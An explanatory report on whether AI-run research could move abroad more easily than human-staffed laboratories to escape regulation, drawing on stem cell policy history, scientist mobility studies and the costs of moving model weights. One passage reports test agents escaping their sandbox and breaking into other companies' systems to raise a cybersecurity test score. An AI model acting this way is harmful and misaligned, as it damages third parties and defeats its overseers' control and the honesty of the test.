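# Whether AI-run research could relocate more easily than human-staffed laboratories

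## What research flight is and what an AI-run laboratory consists of

Research flight is the movement of research from one country to another to escape restrictions. People raise the possibility whenever a government considers limiting a line of research. Artificial intelligence (AI) casts doubt on the usual reply, that scientists seldom emigrate to escape rules, because the companies that build AI systems are handing more of their own research to AI agents. These agents are programs that write code, start experiments and interpret the results with little human help.

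Suppose the United States forbade companies to let agents design and train new models without human review at each step. To continue this work in Canada or the United Arab Emirates, a human-staffed laboratory would have to move several hundred specialists and their families, and obtain visas for them. A laboratory in which agents do most of the research might need to move only some files, a small staff and a contract for computing time. But the computers it depends on might not exist outside the United States.

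### Relocation and displacement

Research flight covers two different events. One is relocation, in which the same organisation or team moves its work to another country. Stability AI, a London company known for its image generators, is a partial example. It kept its London base but, according to the British think tank Onward, says it trains its models entirely outside the United Kingdom. Onward blames British copyright law, which leaves the legality of training uncertain.

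In displacement, someone else does the restricted work abroad and nobody moves. In 2026 American officials restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that was much better at hacking than earlier models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy an equally capable model widely by the end of the year, because Chinese models had historically trailed the best American ones by around eight months. They could do this without any Anthropic employee emigrating. But Chinese developers would have built such models anyway, so only the additional work caused by the American restriction counts as displacement.

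Evidence about relocation does not settle whether displacement occurs, or vice versa. Scientists may have stayed at home under a ban while foreign rivals took over the banned work. If a Chinese laboratory catches up, that does not show whether an American one could close and reopen in Toronto. The two also cause different delays. A laboratory that relocates keeps its lead, so the restriction delays the most advanced work only by the time the move takes. Displaced work starts from wherever the foreign group stands, so the delay is roughly the time that group needs to catch up.

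### What each kind of laboratory needs

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. The Institute for Progress reserves the term "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run from end to end. In AI-run research, which falls between the two, agents choose, write, run and analyse most experiments, and people supervise. How close the leading companies have come to this is disputed.

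A trained model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, stored in a file that anyone who holds it can copy exactly. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Compute means specialised chips and the buildings, power and networks that run them. It is used for training runs, which produce a model's weights, and for inference, which means running a trained model and is how AI research agents do their work. Human laboratories rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and that usually travels with them.

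| What the work needs | Human-staffed laboratory | AI-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and judgement | Scientists, engineers, technicians | Weights of the model behind the agents; a small staff to set goals and supervise |
| Know-how | Tacit knowledge, with papers and notebooks | Code and experiment records; the tacit knowledge of the remaining staff |
| Equipment | Instruments, buildings, computers | Compute for the agents; compute for the experiments they run |
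| Money | Largely salaries and equipment | Largely chips and power |
| Legal permission | To do the research and employ foreign staff | To do the research, send weights abroad, and buy or rent chips |

Toner and colleagues mention several of the more mundane requirements: raising money, hiring, buying or renting hardware, managing it, and maintaining office space. A laboratory still has to do these things even if an agent runs its experiments well. The rest of the comparison is inference from how AI-run and human-staffed laboratories work.

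A company can copy a model's weights to a foreign site and keep using the original at home, whereas a scientist who moves abroad leaves the old laboratory. The company could therefore equip the foreign site long before a restriction took effect and continue its research at home in the meantime, provided the law let it send the weights abroad. The weights could also be stolen. The Institute for Progress considers AI companies currently unable to prevent theft by well-resourced state actors, and such a theft would give a foreign group the restricted laboratory's main asset without anyone relocating.

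Chips, unlike weights and code, cannot be copied, so someone has to make them, ship them and supply the electricity to run them. A relocated laboratory is therefore limited by its binding input, the necessary input that is scarcest at the destination. A team that brings its weights, code and best people but has only a tenth of its former chips can run roughly a tenth of the experiments, however good its agents are.

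### One experiment from idea to result

Anthropic has published an AI-run project small enough to follow from start to finish. The project was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model, the student, when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This represents a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Human researchers chose the problem and the measure of success, which they called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

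PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best attainable score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that brought the student to 70% would have a PGR of 0.5. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the project used nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own work environment, a shared forum, access to an evaluation server and a deliberately vague starting direction.

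A typical experiment in such a laboratory begins with an agent reading earlier methods and other agents' notes. It then proposes a change, such as having the student give less weight to answers the teacher is unsure about, and writes the code to try it. So far the agent has used only inference, on chips that hold Claude's weights. The code then starts a small training run for the student, which uses chips for a different purpose. An evaluation server scores the student's answers to questions kept out of its training. The agent compares the score with earlier ones, posts its findings and begins again. This loop covers the six tasks into which a small study cited by Toner and colleagues divides AI research: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other work.

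Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic reported that the agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 cumulative hours of work, for about $18,000 in computing and model use. That is about $22 per agent-hour. The Decoder reported that the gain then vanished in production.

To repeat the project abroad, a team would need Claude's weights (or permission to use the model remotely), the code, the forum's records, a modest number of chips, and somebody able to pick the next problem. The project's low price is a poor guide to the cost of other AI research, because Anthropic's researchers chose a task with an automatic score, which most research on making AI safe lacks, and the models were cheap to train. At the high end, a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts of power by 2030, according to an Electric Power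 Research Institute projection cited by the Institute for Progress.

### Why the question is live

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed-off environment, got onto the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

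A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the companies that build the most capable models published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with a real risk that capabilities would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is a request to prepare mechanisms, not to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the statement, as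 Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress note.

The signatories wanted an international effort because, they said, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is a general form of the fear of displacement, but they did not discuss whether a company might move. They also did not specify what pacing would consist of, and Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague. The US government had by then shown that it would intervene. Export controls had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks, though the controls applied to access to the finished models and not to the research behind them.

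The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional form of pacing, in which government and industry first specify which automated research activities would pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Only companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to shift staff and compute to other uses: serving existing models to more customers, building applications, making AI research safer, or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

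A company that has to stop a line of research altogether has a strong reason to look abroad. The design weakens that reason, though the Institute does not say so explicitly, because a company that has to move its chips from research to paying customers still has a business at home. The Institute wants the plans to preserve the companies' commercial viability. Some incentive to leave remains, because the leading companies now spend more of their compute on developing new models than on serving the public, and the research they give up might be worth more to them than the extra sales.

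The Institute argues that the United States could probably police its own companies today by threatening legal action, but that this would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. It therefore wants technology for checking how other countries use their chips. By its count, barely 50 people worldwide work on this.

### Who warns that the work will go abroad

People often warn that rules drive AI away, but they mean different things by it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) says OpenAI claims that "regulatory arbitrage", the exploitation of differences between countries' rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI (2025) made a narrower claim in a submission to the US government. It said one of China's advantages is that it could benefit from laws passed by individual American states, because those laws are easier to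 enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is a warning about displacement, in which Chinese competitors gain an advantage without any laboratory moving.

OpenAI came closer to predicting relocation during a copyright dispute in Britain, where the government was considering a rule that would let rights holders keep their works out of AI training. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI replied that infrastructure investment would flow to countries with friendlier rules, that talent would concentrate where training happens, and that researchers would probably leave. It expected people to follow the computers. Anthropic, in a passage that Abiri quotes, told the US government that American developers might be "forced to relocate overseas", but its concern was a shortage of energy.

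These companies had an interest in the policies they asked for, and none of their statements was about a limit on AI-run research. Abiri rejects the general argument and, citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, attributes Europe's technological lag mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Abiri adds that the supposed refuges have rules too, such as the mandatory security assessment in China that delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months. A writer at Lawfare also disputes the belief, common in Washington, that regulating at home amounts to unilateral disarmament, but grants that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid.

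Most of Abiri's evidence comes from rules that firms can follow while carrying on their business, such as emission standards for cars and supervised trials for financial products. A cap on automated research would forbid some of the business itself, so firms that tolerate other rules might still leave to escape a cap. The evidence therefore weakens the companies' broad claim that regulation drives firms away, but it doesn't settle whether a cap would do so.

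A more neutral starting point is a list that Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, drew up of what the worry depends on. The post asks how much American regulation would slow American progress relative to everyone else's, and how bad that would be. Its main questions are these:

- How much would the rule slow research, and how far do leading laboratories already do what it requires?
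- Would China follow the rule voluntarily (Stein-Perlman thinks this very unlikely), or could the United States make its rules bind abroad?
- How much does American progress help Chinese progress, through published research or leaks?
- How far behind is China, and how well can the United States and its allies deny it chips and cloud computing?
- How much safer are American laboratories than Chinese ones?
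- Can an American laboratory effectively move, to China or to any other country, Canada included?
- Would the United States drop the rule once its lead began to shrink?

Stein-Perlman singled out the question about moving, along with the reach of American law abroad, as particularly important, and asked readers who knew the answer to get in touch. One commenter, Lukas Gloor, replied that it probably depends on where very large data centres can be built, since a laboratory that moves needs compute. Gloor suggested Canada or Mexico, but added that Canada would be somewhat likely to adopt the American rule if the US government made the effort.

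### Four views

Views on whether AI-run research could relocate easily differ mainly over which input limits relocation most. One view, based on history, is that people are the main constraint, and that because scientists rarely move to escape rules, a restriction will cause little relocation. A second is that AI-run research could leave easily because agents have replaced most of those people, leaving files that can be copied exactly and a staff small enough to resettle. A third is that computers tie the research down, because the files are of little use without chips, power and buildings that few other countries can supply. A fourth is that legal permission is the main constraint and governments would stop an AI laboratory from leaving, because a state that cared enough to restrict the research would also control the export of weights and chips and pursue the company abroad.

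## The view from history: scientists rarely move to escape rules

If people are the main constraint on relocation, a government that restricts a line of research has little reason to fear that scientists will emigrate. Scientists have grants, colleagues, equipment and families where they live, and few will give these up to continue with one topic. The best-documented test of this view is American research on human embryonic stem cells. From 2001 the US government refused to fund much of it, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden allowed it. The field was new and promising, so scientists had a lot to gain by leaving.

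### What the 2001 policy restricted

Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Scientists grow them in self-renewing cultures called lines, and starting a new line normally destroys an embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated the cells in 1998. Congress had forbidden federal spending on research that creates or destroys embryos since 1996, so a biotechnology company, Geron, paid for his work. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that funds most basic biomedical research at American universities, announced that it would pay for research on lines that others had derived with private money.

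President George W. Bush replaced that plan on August 9, 2001. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, divide the new policy into three parts:

- Federal money could pay for research on lines that already existed.
- Federal money could not pay for deriving new lines or for research on them.
- Private, state and local money remained unrestricted.

The policy therefore limited one source of money rather than banning the research, but it was stricter than it sounded. Bush spoke of more than 60 eligible lines, but five years later Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, counted only 21. All 21 had been grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine. A scientist with federal grants who also wanted to study new lines needed private money and a physically separate laboratory. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem cell institute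 at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that his institute preferred new facilities because accounting for every shared expense would have been "a nightmare".

Louisiana and South Dakota forbade scientists to derive new lines at all. California's voters, by contrast, approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years when they passed Proposition 71 in November 2004, although lawsuits delayed the first grants until April 2006. The federal policy lasted until March 2009.

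### Job offers and intentions

Fears of an exodus grew when Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist in San Francisco, left for the United Kingdom in mid-2001. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, but gave political uncertainty as a key reason.

Levine, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, tried to find out how many others might follow. In the autumn of 2005 Levine contacted 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes and received 365 usable replies. A similar survey in January 2006 drew 1,029 replies from biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. With response rates of 35% and 27%, the surveys may overrepresent people with strong feelings about the policy.

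The stem cell scientists had more opportunities to leave. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) reprints Levine's results for principal investigators, the scientists who head laboratories. Those in stem cell research were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have had any job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. About 12% had both a domestic and a foreign offer, 7.5 times the rate in the comparison group, so the comparison group's rate must have been below 2%.

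These ratios come from a sample of only about 200 stem cell principal investigators, and 12% of them is about 25 people. BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* quotes Levine's warning that the foreign offers were too few "to draw firm conclusions". An offer also shows only that an employer wants a scientist, and employers compete for people in any fashionable field, whether or not research in it is restricted.

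Levine's questions about intentions are more relevant. About 34% of stem cell principal investigators thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in other fields. State policies seem to have mattered. On a ten-point scale of how likely they were to leave, stem cell scientists in restrictive states scored 1.1 points higher than otherwise comparable colleagues.

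But most of the attraction was to places within the country. California accounted for 34% of the stem cell scientists' job offers, compared with 11% of the other group's. Among junior scientists, 21% in stem cell research would have preferred to move to another country, compared with 7% in other fields. Levine attributed this difference mainly to the larger number of foreigners in stem cell research. "Given a choice, most scientists would prefer to stay in the country," Levine told Capitol Weekly.

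### Few people left the country

In *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, Verginer and Riccaboni (2021) used data on actual moves to examine whether the affected scientists had "voted with their feet". The data came from MEDLINE, a database of more than 26 million publications, mostly in the life sciences. Papers list their authors' institutions, so an author who publishes from Boston for two years and then from London has probably moved. They traced American life scientists in this way from 1998 to 2008. They compared scientists whose papers mentioned stem cells and human embryos in their titles or abstracts with three less exposed groups: those who worked on other embryonic stem cells, on other stem cells, or on no stem cells at all.

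For each year, Verginer and Riccaboni estimated the probability that a scientist who changed city had moved abroad. If the policy drove people out, this probability should have risen after 2001 for scientists who worked on human embryonic stem cells but not for the others. For the embryonic stem cell scientists, it stayed level in 2002, rose in 2003 and quickly fell back. By 2006, those who moved were less likely to go abroad than other life scientists who moved. The 2003 rise is statistically significant at the 5% level compared with other stem cell scientists, but not compared with life scientists outside the field. They conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that the policy increased emigration.

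Moves to California changed more. Of the scientists in the affected field who moved to a new city, 5% chose California in 2003, before Proposition 71, and 12% did in 2006. The share then returned to the general average of 7%. Scientists in the field who were already in California became less likely to leave. Verginer and Riccaboni call the overall effect of the laws on relocation "minor but noticeable".

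This is the strongest evidence that scientists stay put, but Verginer and Riccaboni think an exodus failed to happen partly because scientists had somewhere to go within the United States. Emigration seemed to rise only in 2003, before California offered its billions. That is one year and a small number of scientists, but it fits their explanation. A nationwide ban would have applied in California too, and the study cannot show how many scientists would then have gone to Britain or Singapore.

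The method also misses scientists who gave up the subject before they published anything on it. Their departure would have slowed American research without adding to research in other countries. Only 2.7% of the affected scientists worked for commercial organisations, so the result applies to academics who depended on public money and is weak evidence about companies.

### Some of the work moved

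Research can shift to a new place even if hardly any researchers move, because people already there take it up. Human embryonic stem cell research clearly shifted between American states. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that publications grew at similar rates in states with and without their own funding until about 2007, then climbed steeply in states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006 and declined in states that never did. California ended up with 30% of American publications in the field and Massachusetts with 12%.

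Vakili and colleagues also compared countries, using 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells. They classed 34 countries as flexible and ten as constrained, and put the United States in its own category. Most of the constrained countries had made the research illegal. The baseline was other stem cell research and RNA interference, a technique for switching genes off that emerged at about the same time and faced no such restrictions.

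| Share of world publications | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries, which included Germany, Japan and Italy, had less than half the share expected from their work in neighbouring fields, while the flexible countries had more than their usual share. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but the figures do not show how much of the extra work abroad was a response to the bans. Some of it was probably a response to American policy. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described the field as an opportunity for their countries because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it.

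American scientists also worked with foreign colleagues instead of moving abroad. Almost 30% of their papers on human embryonic stem cells had a co-author abroad. They had partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. A project could use new cell lines in a foreign laboratory while the American partners did other parts of the work at home. This arrangement falls between relocation and displacement, because the American scientist keeps the same job and house but still contributes to research that the US government will not fund.

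Deriving new lines, the step that the policy targeted most directly, did suffer. Vakili and colleagues cite Moon and Cho's earlier finding that American scientists performed about 6% worse in derivation research than in the field overall. Between 2002 and 2005, the flexible countries' share of derivation research was 17.8% higher than their share of the whole field. But derivation made up less than a tenth of publications, so a loss there barely affected the national total.

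### Total American output recovered

Furman and colleagues estimated how much research the United States would have produced without the policy. They used a 2001 NIH report to identify the main stem cell papers published before the policy, then counted the later papers that cited them. Scientists normally cite the discoveries they build on, so these citations roughly track follow-on research in each country. Furman and colleagues then did the same for the founding papers on RNA interference.

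The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one field with the change in the other. Suppose American papers citing the RNA interference discoveries tripled over some period, while those citing the stem cell discoveries doubled. If the stem cell papers would also have tripled without the policy, their number was a third below the expected level. Furman and colleagues also compared the United States with other countries and adjusted for the year and the age of each cited paper.

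They found that American research was 35–40% below its expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. The method can miss research that started from entirely new discoveries and did not cite the early papers.

Vakili and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect on total American output. The two results can be reconciled because Vakili and colleagues measured the whole decade. They also noticed a lag at the start, when the field was tiny. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so an early shortfall makes little difference to a total that consists mostly of later papers.

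The recovery had begun by 2004, before the first state grants, $5 million from New Jersey in December 2005. State money, the best-known explanation, therefore cannot have started it, though Vakili and colleagues give it a large part in the recovery, alongside collaboration abroad. States provided $250 million in 2007 alone. Furman and colleagues found that the recovery came from elite universities, which could raise private money, and from American researchers with foreign partners. Researchers at less prestigious universities recovered less. Furman and colleagues put private funding at roughly the level of public funding, though they had little precise data.

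The recovery therefore depended on funding and partners that the policy did not restrict, so it is weak evidence of what happens under a ban. The countries that banned the research are a closer comparison, and their share stayed low over the period as a whole. Most of the American scientists were still in the United States and had found other funding, so the recovery does not show that they had moved abroad to escape the policy.

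### Why scientists stay

Scientists move for better jobs and colleagues, as other professionals do. Petersen (2018), in *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility*, estimated from publication records that about 40% of physicists had moved across a national border at some point. The historical view is only that a restriction on their research seldom outweighs everything else that keeps them in place.

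Azoulay, Ganguli and Graff Zivin (2017), in *The mobility of elite life scientists*, used the careers of 10,051 leading life scientists in the United States to study what influences whether scientists move. More productive scientists were more likely to move, but those who had recently won NIH funding were less likely to. Ganguli, in *Why do scientists move and why should we care?*, suggests that a federal grant may be hard to transfer between institutions. Scientists were also less likely to move if they had good colleagues nearby, and more likely to if they had good colleagues elsewhere.

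Scientists, especially mothers, were less likely to move while their children were between 14 and 17. Long-distance moves became more common just before the oldest child started high school and again after the youngest had finished. The researchers counted any move of at least 50 miles as long-distance, so even changing cities within the United States put these families off. Moving abroad also involves visas, another school system and often another language.

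Levine's survey supports the same conclusion. When stem cell principal investigators chose the most important of eight possible reasons to move, 37% picked the strength of the network of collaborators at the new institution, and only 15% picked state funding for stem cell research. A large enough offer could still attract them. Average interest in working in New Jersey, among principal investigators and their junior colleagues, rose from 3.0 to 6.9 out of ten if the state went ahead with a proposed $380 million programme. Another of Levine's papers, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that permissive rules made a country more attractive but were not the only factor, since China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin.

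Responses to taxes are another measure of how readily talented people leave. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva used patent records from 1977 onwards to follow the world's most successful inventors. They estimated that if a country lets top earners keep 1% more of each extra dollar after tax, the number of its own top inventors who live there rises by only about 0.03%. The number of foreign top inventors, who have already left home or are willing to, rises by about 1%. A ban might provoke a larger response than a tax, which reduces a scientist's income but leaves the work legal.

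### What scientists say they would do under a ban

The best evidence against the historical view is a Dutch-led survey reported in *Policy driven changes in animal research practices* (2019). In March 2017, Bressers, van den Elzen and colleagues asked scientists who experimented on animals whether they would consider moving if their research were no longer allowed where they worked. The Dutch government had recently set a goal of leading the world in animal-free research by 2025. Of 271 respondents, 46% would consider moving themselves or their research, 23% said maybe and 31% said no. Many of those who said maybe or no added that they would collaborate with institutions abroad, so some of their work would still move abroad.

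As in the tax study, people who had moved before were the most willing to go. Of those working outside their native country, 67% would consider moving, compared with 41% of those working in it. A restriction could therefore cause more emigration from a laboratory with many foreign staff than the average scientist's behaviour suggests.

There are good reasons to discount the headline figure. Considering a move commits nobody to making one, and respondents who disliked the government's plans had an incentive to say that they might leave. They could also pass the survey on to colleagues, so nobody knows how many people declined to answer or whether those who answered were typical. The question also combined moving oneself with moving one's research, which may mean only hiring a laboratory abroad. Levine's respondents had likewise expressed a strong interest in leaving their institutions, but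 Verginer and Riccaboni found no lasting rise in emigration in that period.

Still, the Dutch question described an outright ban, while the American policy was a milder limit on funding. Scientists who stayed in Boston because a private donor would pay for their cell lines might truthfully have answered yes to the Dutch question. The historical view is therefore better supported for funding limits, where there is evidence on actual moves, than for bans, where the evidence comes from stated intentions.

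### Whether writers on slowing AI use this argument

None of the studies of stem cells, grants or taxes draws a conclusion about AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), the best-known historical case for slowing AI, argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution or ethical concern. It does not rely on scientists' reluctance to emigrate either. Its examples include nuclear energy, the genetic modification of food, human cloning and vaccine research. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

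Grace does discuss the fear that China would overtake a cautious United States, but answers it in other ways. One answer is that no country gains by building advanced AI first if it would probably kill everyone. Another is that countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, for example, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

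This second answer is relevant to research flight, although Grace does not make the connection. If every capable country adopts the same restriction, a scientist who wants to escape it has nowhere to go. But countries do not always converge. Stem cell research raised ethical objections in many places, but 34 of the 44 other countries that Vakili and colleagues classified allowed it fairly freely.

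Abiri and Stein-Perlman do not appeal to scientists' reluctance to move either. The argument that AI researchers would stay because stem cell scientists did is therefore reconstructed from the studies of scientists' behaviour, not taken from any of these three writers.

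## The view that AI-run research could leave easily

Stem cell scientists stayed in the United States mostly for personal reasons, such as grants, colleagues, children in high school and the trouble of emigrating. AI agents have none of these reasons to stay. If they do most of a laboratory's research, a restriction might push the work abroad even though earlier restrictions moved few scientists.

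Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open-weight models drives their use elsewhere, and writers on AI taxation warn that companies could shift their computing abroad. No single writer makes this whole case, and the comparison between agents and emigrating scientists is this report's reconstruction.

### Moving the files

In an AI-run laboratory, the researcher is largely a file. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to its model card (*Kimi K3*). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a line carrying 10 gigabits per second would transfer in about 37 minutes.

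The published file is smaller because Moonshot uses a compact format that needs only about half a byte per parameter. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the file's size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to send. Even a model with ten times as many parameters as K3, stored at a full byte each, would take just over six hours on the same line.

A laboratory would also want to take its code, training data and experiment records. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments a model divides text into. The other figures below are rough assumptions.

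| What travels | Basis of the estimate | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes |
| Code | A generous guess | 0.1 TB | Under 2 minutes |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens, 4 bytes each | 60 TB | 13 hours |
| Experiment records | 1,000 agents, each writing 10 million tokens a day for a year | 15 TB | 3 hours |
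| Total | | 78 TB | 17 hours |

If the total were ten times as large, the transfer would take a week. Images and video could add much more data, and each petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take about nine days to transfer, but a company could send disks by air instead.

Companies can make weights harder to copy. One defence Gomes lists is the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the machine's operator. A company could encrypt its weights so that only approved chips could unlock them, making a stolen copy useless elsewhere. It could also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, transferring 2.8 terabytes would take 26 days, giving security staff time to notice.

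These measures work against thieves and disloyal employees, but they do not stop a company that has decided to move, because the company controls the keys and sets the speed limit. They would keep the weights in a country only if a government, or somebody else outside the company, had some control over the keys.

### Know-how that used to need people

The weights would be of limited use to a foreign site that did not know how to run a laboratory around them. In the past, much of this knowledge travelled with people. The classic evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study of laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser.

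A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the TEA laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Builders could easily judge whether they had succeeded, because the laser either worked or did not.

In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins recalls that everyone who relied on written articles failed to build a working laser. The circuit diagram showed a wire between an electrode at the top of the laser and a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge. Builders who had only the diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Those who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

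Collins argues that all knowledge rests partly on unstated rules, some of which may be impossible to state. A teacher can explain how to solve an equation, but the pupil must already know many things about symbols, such as that an x in chalk means the same as an x in print.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found the same problem in nuclear weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy and send impersonally, for example as computer files. Tacit knowledge cannot be sent this way.

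Their article in The Independent reports that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, on the grounds that its design work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that proved harder than the physicists had expected.

But a lack of tacit knowledge may only slow newcomers down. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American government experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, tried to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded in designing the bomb but did not have to build it.

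An AI-run laboratory would have more of its know-how in files than a laser laboratory did. Its experiments are programs, and a program contains every setting it needs to run, including those that seemed too minor to mention in a paper. If the laboratory keeps its agents' notes, it also has a record of what failed.

The agents' skill does not fit neatly into MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction. Nobody can write down most of what a model has learned, so in that respect its knowledge is tacit. But anyone with the model's file can copy that knowledge exactly, without meeting the people who trained the model. This is the best reason to think that the laser study is a poor guide to AI-run research.

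Moonshot published a good deal of know-how with K3. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot released the weights with a detailed technical report and three of its training tools. *Kimi K3*, an inventory of the release, lists six software repositories, two of which K3 wrote only as demonstrations.

K3 can also do some AI research. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can improve another model through further training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6.

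None of this proves that the files contain everything needed. Gomes points out that running someone else's model doesn't teach a country to train its own. In a fair equivalent of the laser test, an outside group would train a model as good as K3 from the published report and tools. A company that relocated would have an easier task, because it would also have its unpublished code and whichever employees agreed to go.

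Some know-how also depends on the hardware. Moonshot ran its tests on Nvidia's H20 chips, and it used a version of one benchmark whose speed requirements and reference solutions had been recalibrated for those chips. A laboratory that changed chips when it moved might have to adjust its code, and the engineers who knew how might have stayed behind.

Staff also judge which problems matter and which results to trust. In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, people chose the problem, and the agents' large gain later disappeared in production. It is uncertain how many people a laboratory needs for these decisions, but a company moving abroad would have to persuade them to come or find replacements there.

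### Copying instead of moving

A company could copy its AI agents to a foreign site while the originals kept working at home, so trying out the site would cause little disruption, less than a family would face in trying out emigration. The company could use the site only for the line of research it expected the government to forbid, and close it if the restriction never came.

Copying also avoids the losses a human team suffers when it moves. Some members refuse to go, and those who move may lose the colleagues they worked with best. The stem cell scientists in Levine's survey cared more about collaborators than about anything else. An agent's collaborators are mostly other agents, and the company can copy all of them.

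Agents also have no families to move, no visas to obtain and no careers that would suffer if the foreign laboratory failed. This would make a relocation easier to carry out, but executives, investors and senior researchers would decide whether to relocate, and they do have families, careers and property in the home country. They might refuse to open a foreign site that could get them into legal trouble, even if the agents could easily work there.

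Every additional copy also needs chips to run on, and the copies go out of date. Moonshot released K3's weights in July 2026. By October 23 it was selling access to a successor, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A foreign site that received its weights only once would soon be working with an old model. To keep up, it would need either regular deliveries of new weights from home, which a government could interrupt, or enough computing power to train its own successors.

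Copying models abroad helps most before a restriction takes effect, while the company can still legally send new versions. After that, a site that cannot train its own models would fall further behind any competitor that can.

### Taxes and the movement of computing

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres would encourage companies to move computation to another state or country. Unless governments coordinate their taxes, they write, "mobile firms may simply shift where they train and run models". Data centres, ownership of intellectual property and reported profits could move too.

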